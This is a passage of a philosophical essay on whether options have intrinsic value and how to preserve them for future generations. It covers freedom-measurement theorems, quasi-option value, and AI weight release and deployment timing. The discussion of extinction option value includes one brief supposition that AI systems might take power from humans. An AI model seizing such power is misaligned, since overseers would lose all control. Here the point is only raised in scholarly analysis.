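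Defenders of intrinsic value could also deny that any option is dominated. Followers of David Hume hold that reason does not dictate what people should want, so nobody is irrational merely for preferring to pay. Gustafsson replies that defenders who take this view can no longer explain why the car with the defective gearbox adds nothing. Some of them will not mind. *Freedom counts*, a survey of 4,902 people in ten countries by Ferreira et al., found that an overwhelming majority attached intrinsic value to freedom, and that a large majority used the size of option sets to judge how much freedom they offered. People who simply count options are unlikely to agree that dominated ones never matter, though this does not show that their view is consistent.

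### One-option sets and transitivity

Sen seems to deny that situations without a choice are on a par. He imagines someone who decides to spend Sunday reading Shakespeare's *Cymbeline* when he could have read any book he owned. He would be less free if somebody made him read the reminiscences of a matinee idol instead. He would also be less free if somebody ordered him to read *Cymbeline*, but Sen thinks it absurd to say he would be equally unfree in both cases. If that is a difference in freedom of choice, then {free} may offer better freedom of choice than {buy}, and step 7 fails.

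Gustafsson replies that the order leaves the reader no choice, whatever he would have chosen. He thinks Sen has in mind a wider freedom to lead the life one would choose, and the order to read *Cymbeline* interferes with that freedom less. Gustafsson once thought that one-option sets could differ in freedom of choice, because some come closer to satisfying a wide range of tastes, but he has given up that view.

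Sen's wider freedom may well matter more to successors than freedom of choice does. A generation stuck with an excellent constitution is surely better off than one stuck with a terrible one. But that is because its arrangements suit it better, and someone who cares only about outcomes can recognise this without valuing unused options.

Kramer denies that one-option sets exist. He argues that whenever a person is free to do something, she is also free not to do it. Even if an unstoppable wall is pushing her along, she can walk ahead of it or let it push her. Gustafsson replies that an option in his sense can be something that happens to a person, not only an action. Being moved by the wall, however it comes about, is then the only member of a one-option set. This is partly a matter of definition, but it has a practical advantage, because if having to accept a free policy counted as having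 no options, gaining the chance to refuse it would look like gaining two options instead of one.

Doubts about transitivity seem less promising. The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu suggest that the weight of different considerations may vary with a person's values and a society's customs, so comparisons made in different contexts might not be transitive. Gustafsson replies that the person and the society can stay the same throughout the insurance example. Allowing rational people to have different preferences does not help either, since rationality can still require each of them to have a single, transitive ranking.

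### Jones and Sugden's earlier theorem

Gustafsson's theorem is a variation on one that Peter Jones and Robert Sugden published in 1982. They imagined a prisoner who learns that the guards will no longer lock the cells but will shoot anyone who comes out. On their principles, adding an option makes a choice more valuable if and only if someone could reasonably prefer that option to all the others, and all situations with only one option have the same value.

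Suppose the prisoner's only option is getting shot. Adding the option of staying in his cell makes his choice more valuable, because he can reasonably prefer it. Now suppose his only option is staying in his cell. Adding the option of getting shot makes his choice no more valuable. It follows that, in terms of choice, having only the option of staying in his cell is better than having only the option of getting shot, even though he has no choice in either case.

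Gustafsson thinks this theorem is easier to avoid than his own. The prisoner who gains the option of staying in his cell gains a much better outcome, but choosing between staying there and being shot is not a clear example of valuable freedom. So one can deny that adding a reasonable option always makes the choice more valuable. The Value of Rational Diversity avoids this problem because it applies only where rational people may prefer either option.

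Jones and Sugden drew a different lesson from their paradox. They thought that "the value of choice" has two meanings. An option set may be valuable because it can satisfy many different reasonable preferences, or because it requires the chooser to make a significant decision. They thought each condition looks right on one of these meanings, and that people shift between the two without noticing. Gustafsson replies that the inconsistency returns for the overall value of choice, which takes both meanings into account.

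That reply is too quick, because a value that combines the two measures need not satisfy every condition. {free} is better than {buy} if we judge option sets by the range of tastes they can satisfy, since a free policy suits everyone and a paid one does not. But {buy, skip} is better than {buy, skip, free} if we judge them by how significant a decision they require, because the free policy leaves little to decide. Someone who values both has a reason to doubt step 7 and another to doubt step 4.

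Brown Weiss's concern that later generations should be able to satisfy their own values, whatever those turn out to be, is closer to the first meaning. Under that meaning, one option that suited everybody would be as good as a hundred. The reason to leave later generations many options is then that no single option is likely to suit them all, which is a claim about outcomes.

Applying either theorem in practice also requires knowing which preferences are reasonable. Costella notes that philosophers disagree about what makes a preference reasonable, and that working it out from a person's own deeper values takes knowledge that even the person may lack. Gustafsson's argument needs only one clear case of dominated diversity, so this doesn't refute it. But given this difficulty, people today should be slow to assume that nobody in two centuries could reasonably want a given option.

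### Options that do harm

The remaining condition is that adding options never makes a choice less valuable. One could reject it by counting only the options that a rational person could pick. Then {buy, skip} has two such options and {buy, skip, free} has only one, so adding the free policy would make the choice less valuable.

Gustafsson imagines that the free policy is only very slightly better than what each person would otherwise have picked. On this proposal, people would lose a valuable choice and gain almost nothing, so getting another good option would leave them worse off overall. He thinks no liberal should accept this. Dworkin's cases, such as prenatal testing, depend on burdens like pressure from relatives, which one can leave out of the insurance example. One can also set aside the worry that people find it hard to choose from very many options, since the proof never needs more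 than three.

Temptation is a more serious problem, because it can make a person less able to take the options he already had. Côté (2020), in *Weakness of will and the measurement of freedom*, argues that having an option is a matter of degree. A man locked in a room with a combination lock on the door can get out if he enters the right numbers, but he is very unlikely to guess them. Côté measures how accessible an option is by the probability that a person would succeed in taking it if he intended to.

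In one of his examples, Willy and Regina can each spend every evening for a week applying for jobs, solving logic problems, writing an essay or going drinking with friends. Both have resolved to work, but Willy is weak-willed and usually ends up in the pub. Regina's options are all fully accessible, so she scores four. Suppose that Willy is certain to manage a drink but has only a 40 per cent chance of sticking to each kind of work, which gives him a total of 2.2. If his friends leave town, he loses the option of drinking with them. But if his chance of sticking to each kind of work then rises to 90 per cent, his total rises to 2.7, so he is freer with one fewer option.

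If Côté is right, adding options can do harm even when all the old ones formally remain. This doesn't by itself defeat Gustafsson's theorem, because the proof requires the condition only in the insurance case, where the offer of a free policy tempts nobody away from anything better. He can therefore restrict the condition to choices without temptation. But the exception may matter a good deal to anyone trying to conserve options. A generation that leaves its successors an easy way to squander an inheritance may make them less able to keep it, even though it has taken nothing from them.

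## Whether infinitely many options can be counted or compared

Gustafsson's proof needs only three options, but a generation that inherits a country has far more. Anyone who tells the living not to narrow their successors' options seems to need a way to distinguish a wide set of options from a narrow one. This is difficult because the same act can count as one option or a thousand, depending on how people describe it. Many choices also run along a continuous range, such as the height of a building or the rate of a tax, so they contain infinitely many options under any description.

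### One act under many descriptions

A driver who signals a turn by hand moves her arm, extends it out of the window and signals. Alvin Goldman held that acts differ whenever they have different properties, so she does three things at once. She probably also cools her hand, and nobody could complete the list. Donald Davidson held that she does one thing, moving her arm, and that the rest are descriptions of it.

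Côté explains why this dispute matters for measuring freedom. Steiner proposed dividing the number of a person's actions that nobody prevents by the total number of prevented and unprevented actions. Someone who can do 30 things but is prevented by others from doing 10 more scores three quarters. If every new description adds an action, both numbers grow without end and the fraction becomes meaningless.

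Economists who rank option sets usually avoid the dispute by fixing a finite list of options, at whatever level of detail suits their question. Côté defends this practice. To compare people's freedom of speech, he would sort speech into kinds, such as religious speech and criticism of the government, instead of counting every sentence a citizen could say. But the choice of categories, which someone has to make on successors' behalf, can determine the result. Burning all but one novel and one atlas in a library removes no options if the books are listed only as fiction and non-fiction, but it removes nearly all of them if the books are listed by title.

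Counting only the options a person has in mind would also keep the number finite, since nobody can think of infinitely many things. But it would leave out options people have without realizing it, such as a prisoner's option to leave through an unlocked door he never thinks to try, and it would assign no options to successors who do not yet exist, since they have nothing in mind.

### The counting theorem

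Suppose, though, everybody accepts some finite list of options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible axioms then leave only one way to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer. The economist James Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, states the axioms as follows.

- **Anonymity.** Any two sets with only one option offer equal freedom.
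- **Strict monotonicity.** Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, does not change how they rank.

A traveller's options show how the axioms work together.

1. {train} and {blue car} offer equal freedom, by anonymity.
2. {train, red car} and {blue car, red car} offer equal freedom, by independence, because the red car has joined both sets.
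3. {blue car, red car} offers more freedom than {blue car}, by strict monotonicity.
4. {blue car, red car, train} offers more freedom than {blue car, train}, by independence, because the train has joined both sets.

More steps of the same kind show that any two sets of equal size tie and that a larger set always ranks above a smaller one. So the only ranking that satisfies the axioms is the one that orders sets by their number of options. By step 2, however, a traveller who can choose between a train and a car is no freer than one who can choose only the colour of her car. According to Côté, Pattanaik and Xu found the counting rule absurd and later rejected conditions that had led them to it.

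It is less clear which axiom is at fault. Foster blames anonymity because it does the most to force the result. If he weakens strict monotonicity, so that an extra option never reduces freedom but need not increase it, only two rankings remain possible, counting and a ranking on which all sets tie. If he also drops the part of independence about removing options, the remaining rankings count up to some number and then stop. Under a limit of three, for instance, a fourth option adds nothing. This resembles the cap that lets defenders of non-specific value avoid the objection from Pellegrino's pebble-stackers, and it has the same drawback for a society already above the limit.

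Foster thinks counting would be reasonable if people knew only how many options there were. But people usually know which options are better, and he sees no reason to ignore that when comparing sets that each contain only one option. Côté disagrees, and thinks it obvious that two people with no choice are equally unfree. Gustafsson's proof relies on the same condition.

The traveller's case gives a reason to blame independence instead. A red car does much more for someone who has only a train than for someone who already has a blue car. Step 2 uses only the part of the axiom about adding options, which Foster considers fundamental to the idea of freedom. But replacing it with a rule about variety is not easy. Côté reports a proof by the philosopher Martin van Hees that, with at least four possible options, no transitive ranking can judge additions purely by how much each new option differs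 from the most similar option already in the set.

### Parks of every size

The theorem holds only for finite sets, because its proof adds options one at a time and so never reaches an infinite set. Suppose successors could build a square park with sides of any length from 0 to 1 kilometre, and the living prevent them from building any with sides longer than half a kilometre. How much have the successors lost?

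Mathematicians compare the sizes of infinite sets by pairing their members. Each remaining park can be paired with the original park whose sides are twice as long, so the park of 0.5 kilometres goes with the park of 1. Every park in each set has exactly one partner, so the successors have as many parks to choose from as before the restriction. The same would be true if the living had ruled out every park with sides longer than one metre.

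But the remaining parks are only some of the original ones, so the successors have lost something if we compare the sets by whether one contains the other. Anonymity and strict monotonicity therefore conflict if we extend them to sets of any size. Anonymity implies that the two sets tie because they have equally many members, while strict monotonicity ranks the original set higher because it contains all the remaining parks and others too.

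Measuring the range of options seems more sensible, but the result depends on how we label them. The sides of the square parks could be anything up to 1 kilometre and can now be anything up to 0.5, so by side length the successors have lost half their options. By area, the range has shrunk from 1 square kilometre to 0.25, so they have lost three quarters. Switching from side length to area relabels each policy *x* as *y* = *x*². With other labels the loss can be almost anything. If we use the tenth power of the side, the successors lose 99.9 per cent, and if we use the tenth root they lose about 7 per cent.

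For parks, area may be the better measure, because land is the scarce resource. Often there is no such reason to prefer one measure. Someone could measure a range of speed limits by speed, by journey time or by the energy of a crash, which rises with the square of the speed, and each would give a different loss. *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2000) covers infinite sets whose members are quantities of several goods, such as the combinations of bread and cloth that a shopper can afford. There, too, different axioms lead to different ways of representing the ranking. Bread can at least be measured in kilograms, but there is no unit for measuring a society's possible constitutions.

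### Carter's physical measure

Carter looks for a unit that does not depend on anybody's description. Following Davidson, he treats every act as a bodily movement, and he divides space and time into a grid of small blocks, so that a person can trace only finitely many paths through it. A path counts for more when its foreseeable consequences take up more space and time. If one person can start an avalanche by clapping and another can't, the first person has more freedom, in proportion to the region the avalanche would cover. When two acts would have overlapping consequences, such as firing the same gun with the left hand or the right, Carter counts the overlap only once.

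This removes the problem with labels, since a park occupies the same ground whether a surveyor lists it by side or by area. It is less clear whether it measures the right thing. Côté asks why Carter needs to count acts at all, when he could measure the whole region of space and time that a person could affect. On this simplified version, if every possible park starts from the same corner of a square kilometre, the restriction removes three quarters of the region the successors could affect. But if they can put a park anywhere in the square, the smaller parks together still cover all of it, so the successors lose nothing by this measure, even though they can never have a large park.

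Carter hopes to explain why variety matters by how much options overlap physically. Two brands of detergent wash the same clothes in the same machine, so the second adds little. Côté replies that physical overlap is often a poor measure of similarity. Twenty-six pizzerias in different streets barely overlap, though they offer much the same dinner. Someone at a computer can watch a film, mark essays or play chess in the same chair with almost the same movements. Carter can include more distant consequences, but the difference between watching a film and marking essays hardly lies in how much space their consequences fill.

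People who agreed on how to count actions could still disagree about the formula for measuring freedom. Suppose one person can do 30 things and others stop her from doing 10 more, while a second person can do 8 things and others stop him from doing 2 more. By Steiner's fraction, the second person is freer, with 0.8 against 0.75. If we subtract the prevented actions from the available ones, as Côté suggests we might, the first is freer, with 20 against 6. The first is also freer under Kramer's version, which squares the numerator. This matters for generations because the living often create many new options and forbid some of them. If successors started from the second person's position and gained 22 available actions and 8 prohibitions, they would be less free by Steiner's fraction.

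Nobody could carry out Carter's measurements in practice, so he suggests the market value of a person's resources and skills as a rough indicator. Like the value of Brown Weiss's trust fund, that figure could stay the same while diversity fell.

### Comparing sets by inclusion

On a more modest approach, one set offers more than another only if it contains everything in the other and something else as well. This gives the right answer about the parks, works for infinite sets and does not depend on labels. But it leaves most pairs of sets unranked, and Foster describes its incompleteness as severe. If we pick two sets at random from ten possible options, one contains the other only about 11 per cent of the time. With twenty options the figure falls to about 0.6 per cent. If a decision opens one option and closes another, this approach cannot compare the sets of options before and after it.

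Comparing sets by inclusion is still hard to avoid for anyone who, like Brown Weiss, refuses to predict what successors will value. Foster considers a person who does not yet know which of several possible preferences she will have. He counts one set as at least as good as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every one of those preferences. If only one preference is possible, the set with the better best option ranks higher. As the possible preferences multiply, fewer pairs of sets can be ranked. If she might have any preference at all, one set is at least as good as another only if it contains every option in the other, because she might turn out to like a missing option best.

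One solution, proposed by Kenneth Arrow, is to assign a probability to each preference and average the results. Foster notes that if every possible ranking of the options is equally likely, Arrow's method can reduce to counting the options. Strict neutrality about successors' values therefore leads either to a comparison that rarely gives an answer or to one that fails when there are infinitely many options. To avoid both problems, the living have to assume something about what their successors will want.

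### Grouping options by the interests they serve

Options may matter because of the different interests they serve. On this view, the economist Itai Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, assigns values to attributes of options, such as being fast, comfortable or cheap, and adds up the values of the attributes that at least one option in the set has. Suppose being fast is worth 3 and the other two attributes are worth 2 each. A fast, comfortable blue car gives a total of 5. Adding an otherwise identical red car leaves the total at 5, but adding a cheap train raises it to 7. Splitting one option into a thousand descriptions doesn't change the total, and an infinite set of options still has a finite total as long as the list of attributes is finite.

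The parks become easier to assess too. Suppose children can play in a park of almost any size, herons need sides of at least 300 metres to nest, and deer need at least 700. Successors then lose the chance to have deer under the restriction, whether the surveyor works in lengths or in areas. If no interest requires a park with sides longer than half a kilometre, they lose nothing.

Carter objects that such a measure makes the concept of overall freedom redundant, as Ronald Dworkin and Kymlicka had argued. Sher doubts that the distinction between specific and non-specific value is as sharp as Carter thinks. Sher's method can also count an attribute that nobody will use. He imagines Ann, who would never criticise the government because she thinks she owes it loyalty. Being able to criticise it has no instrumental value for her, but many people would still object if the government took that option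 away, and Sher allows a separate value for having access to it. A critic who cares only about outcomes can set that value at zero, so both sides can use the method to state their disagreement, but the method doesn't settle it.

Sher says explicitly that someone has to judge which attributes matter and how much. He also shows that people's real options depend on how others behave. Suppose that, one time in six, someone else wants a shared bicycle when you do. People who expect to need it soon will keep it in their rooms, so it may be missing one time in three. The living can therefore pass on a rule of common ownership without knowing how much each successor will be able to use the bicycle.

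### Sugden on opportunity without measurement

Robert Sugden, whose 1982 theorem with Jones concerned the value of choice, once tried to find a suitable measure of opportunity. *The Metric of Opportunity* (Sugden 1998) describes a growing challenge to the practice of judging social arrangements by how far they satisfy people's preferences, and a proposal to judge them by people's opportunities instead. In *Measuring Opportunity*, Sugden argued for measuring how much opportunity people have to satisfy preferences in general, because their actual preferences are often unstable or inconsistent.

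Sugden later gave up on measuring opportunity. The subtitle of *Opportunity as a space for individuality* (2003) refers to the value of opportunity "and the impossibility of measuring it". *Opportunity as Mutual Advantage* (2010) argues that measures based on the contents of a person's option set miss open-ended aspects of opportunity that liberals should value. It proposes a conception of opportunity that needs no explicit list of options.

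One town might publish a list of a thousand kinds of shop that people may open, while another lets anyone open any shop that harms nobody. No one can list the second town's options, because some are businesses that nobody has invented yet, and this is a large part of the town's appeal. The conservation principle has a similar appeal, since successors may want to do things that nobody alive can describe.

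Something can be valuable even if nobody can measure it, as friendship is. But without a measure of opportunity, a government cannot tell whether a reservoir that opens some opportunities and closes others increases opportunity on balance. Brown Weiss's phrase "on balance" implies that such comparisons are possible, but Sugden's view gives a reason to think some never will be.

### Decisions about AI

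Suppose a company has trained a powerful AI model and must decide whether to publish its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. If it publishes them, people can adapt the model in infinitely many ways, but nobody can ever again keep it from those who would misuse it. If it keeps them secret, it can still publish them later, but outsiders lose this year's chances to study and change the model. Either decision opens infinitely many paths and closes infinitely many others. Counting the paths doesn't show which decision leaves more options open, neither set of open paths contains the other, and there is no scale for measuring them.

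An instruction to "minimise the options lost" therefore gives the company no guidance, because its managers could defend either decision by describing the options in a way that favours it. Programmers who reward simulated agents for keeping options open can count those options only because they have already fixed the list of possible states, and nobody has such a list for the real world.

A rule against removing a named option is much easier to follow than one that requires counting options. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, automated militaries enforce a treaty between two countries. If a rule requires that the two governments always be able to end the treaty together, lawyers can check whether the treaty has a termination clause, and engineers can test whether the military systems obey it.

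A useful rule would name the option precisely, specifying who can end the treaty, how quickly and what they would lose by doing so. If ending it required the consent of every country on Earth, the option would formally remain open but be almost useless. Côté makes this point about options that people are very unlikely to succeed in taking. Named options can also conflict, because the company cannot both let everyone study the weights and keep them from people who would misuse them.

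A list of named options also leaves out whatever its writers failed to imagine, which is Sugden's worry. They can partly allow for this by including general powers, such as repealing a law, replacing a system or trying an alternative in one region first, because successors can use these for purposes nobody now foresees. But the size of the option set cannot explain why the power to end a treaty belongs on the list and the power to build ever more varieties of chatbot does not. The writers have to justify such choices by what successors are likely to need or what the living owe them.

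## Decision models in which options are kept because we may learn

Someone who denies that options have value of their own can still want to keep many of them, just because they expect that whoever chooses later will know more than people do now. Economists have studied this reason since the 1960s, and their models show how much of Brown Weiss's principle a critic who cares only about outcomes can accept.

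### Choosing a menu before choosing a dish

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, analysed choices in which people first choose a set of options and later pick one from it. Suppose Omar has to book a restaurant today for Saturday. One serves only fish, another only steak, and a third both. If he already knew he would want fish, the third restaurant would be no better than the first. Kreps's theory also covers people who prefer the third to either of the others.

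Suppose Omar is equally likely to want fish or steak on Saturday. The dish he wants will be worth 10 to him, and the other one 4. Booking either a fish restaurant or a steakhouse is worth 7 on average, but booking a restaurant that serves both is worth 10. If that restaurant also served lentils, which he always likes less than fish, booking it would still be worth 10.

Kreps proved that anyone whose choices among option sets meet two conditions chooses as if doing this kind of sum. Extra options must never make a set worse, and options that add nothing to a set must still add nothing once the set has grown. The person then ranks sets as if they had listed the tastes they might turn out to have, found the best option in each set for each taste, and added up the values. This ranking escapes Gustafsson's theorem because it doesn't treat all one-option sets as equal.

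Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended the analysis and drew on Kreps's later idea that people may want flexibility because something could happen that they cannot foresee. In their model, Omar can value having other dishes to choose from without knowing why he might go off fish. This partly answers Sugden's worry about opportunities nobody can list, though the dishes themselves still have to be on the menu. The model also allows for people who sometimes prefer a smaller set of options, like a dieter who would rather the restaurant had no cake.

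Kreps's theory also makes the dispute over intrinsic value harder to settle by watching what people choose. Sher reports a proof by Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe that ranking option sets by the diversity of their attributes is formally equivalent to ranking them by a preference for flexibility. So if someone ranks sets by variety because she values it in itself, an imaginary person who is merely unsure of her future tastes would rank them the same way. But the first person has to judge which attributes matter, while the second needs evidence about what people are likely to want.

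Omar books for himself, but people alive today choose which options later generations will have. They can still reason as he does, provided they care how well later generations fare by the tastes those generations will have.

### What waiting is worth

Omar gives up nothing by having the longer menu, but keeping options open usually requires some sacrifice, such as the crops that could be grown if a forest were cleared. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the French economist Claude Henry, in work of the same year, examined when that sacrifice is worthwhile.

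The OECD handbook *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains their idea with a forest. Its owners know what the land would yield as farmland but not what the forest is worth, since it may contain valuable genetic information. Keeping the forest permanently is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Sparing it now and clearing it later is worth 140. Owners who wait to find out will keep the forest if it is valuable and clear it if it isn't. If the two cases are equally likely, waiting is worth 230 on average, compared with 190 for a promise never to clear the forest.

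Waiting is therefore better than preserving the forest for ever, and the handbook shows that this holds whenever clearing would be better in the bad case. This reasoning counts against any early, irreversible commitment, including a commitment to conserve, though people often cite it in favour of conservation.

Now suppose a government must decide whether to let a company deploy an AI system that nobody could withdraw afterwards. Deployment has a 60 per cent chance of doing good worth 100 and a 40 per cent chance of doing harm worth 120. Never deploying it is worth 0. Waiting loses 10, because people go without the benefits in the meantime.

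| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 | 12 |
| Wait, learn the truth, deploy only if it is good | 0.6 × 100 − 10 | 50 |
| Wait, learn nothing, deploy anyway | 12 − 10 | 2 |

If waiting reveals whether the system is good, its advantage over the best immediate decision is 50 − 12 = 38, which is the quasi-option value. This value depends on deployment being irreversible, on real uncertainty, and on information that arrives in time. If the government could withdraw the system at no cost, it should deploy at once and withdraw it if harm appeared. If it already knew that the system was good, waiting would waste 10. If a year of study taught it nothing, waiting would leave it with 2 instead of 12.

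Economists disagree about what to call these quantities. Some use "quasi-option value" for the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting, which here is 50 − 2 = 48. *Option value*, a wiki entry for effective altruists, warns that a positive quasi-option value is not a reason to wait. If waiting cost 50 instead of 10, learning would still add 48, but waiting would be worth only 10, so the government should deploy now.

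The same reasoning applies to a firm deciding whether to build a factory. In an example from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, which the entry repeats, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 now, but next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now has an expected profit of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $773, even though the firm misses a year's sales. The firm keeps its option open only because it expects to make more money by waiting.

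The OECD handbook makes a similar point about nature. It advises against adding quasi-option value to a forest's other values, because quasi-option value is only a gain from deciding with better information. Few researchers have measured it. Bulte and colleagues estimated it for forests in Costa Rica and found that it justified somewhat more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary considerations such as the forests' value to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues asked 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. Respondents put the cost of losing a year in which to learn more at over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement. That share is large, but it comes from a small survey about hypothetical payments.

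Li (2026) claims in *Metis AI* that AI systems that maximise expected value will commit too early because they underrate quasi-option value. But every figure in the table is an expected value, and the government maximises expected value by waiting. A system would commit too early only if its designers did not include waiting among its options, or if it underestimated how much it would learn.

### When the later chooser gets it wrong

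So far the later government has always acted on what it learned. Suppose instead that it makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the system is good or harmful. Blocking a good system loses 100, and 60 per cent of systems are good. Deploying a harmful one loses 120, and 40 per cent are harmful. Errors therefore reduce the expected value of waiting by 60*e* + 48*e*, to 50 − 108*e*. This is less than the 12 from deploying now once *e* exceeds about 0.35. If the later government chooses at random, *e* is 0.5 and waiting is worth −4, which is worse than never deploying.

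Writers who study risks of suffering on an astronomical scale have used this weakness against a popular argument for preventing human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims should preserve, and ideally improve, "our ability to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly". Extinction would permanently end that ability. MacAskill added in 2014 that if humanity survives, it can always let itself die out later or, more realistically, reduce its numbers. So even someone who doubts that the future will be good seems to have a reason to prevent extinction until people know more.

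Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, replies that the option is valuable only if successors are able and motivated to change course. But if they are that capable and altruistic, the future would probably be good anyway, and they would have little need for the option. In the futures people fear most, successors are unwise, cruel or unable to coordinate, so the option would be worth little.

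*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* (2023), an online post, brings together several versions of this objection. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm in bad futures to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people can now. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that civilisations spread across distant star systems might be unable to coordinate, and that if AI systems had taken power, humans would no longer be the ones deciding. The post concludes that some effort should shift from ensuring survival to improving the futures in which humanity survives. It doesn't recommend making extinction more likely.

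The government's decision shows why the objection is serious. Learning helps only when the system is harmful, because otherwise the government would have deployed it anyway. If successors always decide correctly about good systems but always deploy harmful ones, waiting is worth 60 − 48 − 10 = 2, the same as if they had learned nothing.

But this makes deploying now the better choice only if successors are very bad. If they approve every good system, they would also have to let through about four in five of the harmful ones. That calculation assumes that the harm stays at 120, though, and malicious rulers might find ways to do far more damage than the present government could.

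Rozendal's argument is also strongest when the danger comes from the successors themselves. A decent and capable government can still do terrible harm because nobody knew a system was dangerous. Finding out is worth the full 48 to such a government. Lukas Gloor, whose version of the objection the post quotes, grants that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so. One of his reasons is that later generations will know more and may discover that failing to act causes more suffering than people now suppose.

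Bostrom wants people to preserve and improve the ability to steer the future, which suggests another reply. In the example, better institutions could reduce *e*. Cutting *e* from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the value of waiting from 6.8 to 28.4, so courts, elections and independent research may be worth more than most of the particular options people could leave to their successors.

The value of *e* depends on what counts as an error. One commenter on the post says that the argument works best when the options kept open are his own, because humanity as a whole might make the opposite choices, such as severe punishment for outsiders. Someone who treats every departure from their own values as a mistake will expect a high *e* from almost any successor, and will see little point in leaving them options. Brown Weiss would reject that standard, since she wants later generations to be able to satisfy their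 own values. Anyone who thinks the living owe successors options can provide them without asking how they will be used, but a critic who cares only about outcomes has to ask, and has to judge those outcomes by some standard.

### When to deploy AI

In the table, a government must deploy a technology everywhere or nowhere, but real governments rarely face that choice. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions about quasi-option value change when people can develop a little at a time.

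Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model the gradual adoption of AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that switched will be unable to switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to get rid of language models even after finding that they harm learning. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so a planner becomes more willing to adopt the new technology.

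A sector should switch once its extra output from switching exceeds its expected loss from getting stuck. In their numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, a coming disaster takes twenty years on average to arrive, and half the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. At the start, a sector that has switched therefore has a 0.5 per cent chance per year (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5) of getting stuck in a disaster. In the safest sector, the damage from the new technology would exactly cancel its output, so getting stuck would mean losing everything the old technology would have produced, worth fifty years of current output at their discount rate. The expected yearly loss is a quarter of a year's output, so even this sector should wait until the new technology produces 25 per cent more than the old one. After twenty years without a disaster, the chance that one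 is coming falls to about 8 per cent and the required advantage to about 10 per cent.

More dangerous sectors should wait longer to adopt the new technology. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, adoption across all sectors should take about forty years. If the new one improves by 3.8 per cent, it should take almost sixty. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because a short delay sacrifices little compared with the huge benefits still available afterwards. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster progress is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

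The planner in this model does not value options for their own sake. She keeps a sector on the old technology while the chance of disaster is high, and gives up that option once the chance has fallen far enough. Winter and Bullock go further in *Radical Optionality*, arguing that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should favour radical efforts to maximise optionality. Acemoglu and Lensman's result supports the more modest aim of keeping some options for some time.

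It also depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people learn about the technology's dangers at the same rate however many sectors use it. If people can discover the dangers only by using the technology, a society that holds off in every sector learns nothing, like the government that ended up with 2. The economists acknowledge that early use might teach people more or might raise the risk, and suggest that future work study trials in a few sectors.

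Private firms would adopt too fast in this model, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be a disaster for democracy and still be profitable for social media companies. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector could correct this. A uniform tax could slow adoption but not change its order, while temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors could change the order. The economist Joshua Gans finds that making firms liable for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance, because courts can use information that regulators did not yet have. Liability seems less promising for harms too large for anyone to pay for.

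*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* raises a related worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Deploying AGI at a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble even for humanity as a whole. Selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Giving them better safety techniques might therefore not make the world safer, because they might deploy sooner.

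Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replies to writers who want a global ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, by considering what people now alive would lose through delay. He assumes that they have forty years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded, he thinks medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old's, so that people would live about 1,400 years on average. Launching it now would then raise average life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone exceeded about 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 years is roughly forty. This comparison leaves out the option of launching later at lower risk, and people's reluctance to gamble with the years they already have.

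Bostrom's later models add both. A delay of less than ten years is usually best unless the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses slowly. If safety improves very fast, people don't need to wait long, and if it hardly improves, waiting gains them little. The longest delays make sense when progress is fairly slow but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile.

He expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study a system capable of general intelligence. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. Regular safety tests improve the result, because decision-makers can launch early if a system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. He notes that the tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on them, which is again the problem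 of the later chooser.

A delay also closes options. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, so roughly 620 million would die during a ten-year delay. If a safe system would have saved them, they lose every option that a longer life would have given them. The old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young, who can wait longer for a safer one. A pause could also close options for people who come later, if it became a permanent ban or required such strict enforcement that countries became more authoritarian.

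The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for rushing abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic predicted that people would quote the calculations as general support for acceleration, although the calculations leave out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom answered that he does not claim that counting only existing people is the correct view, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one.

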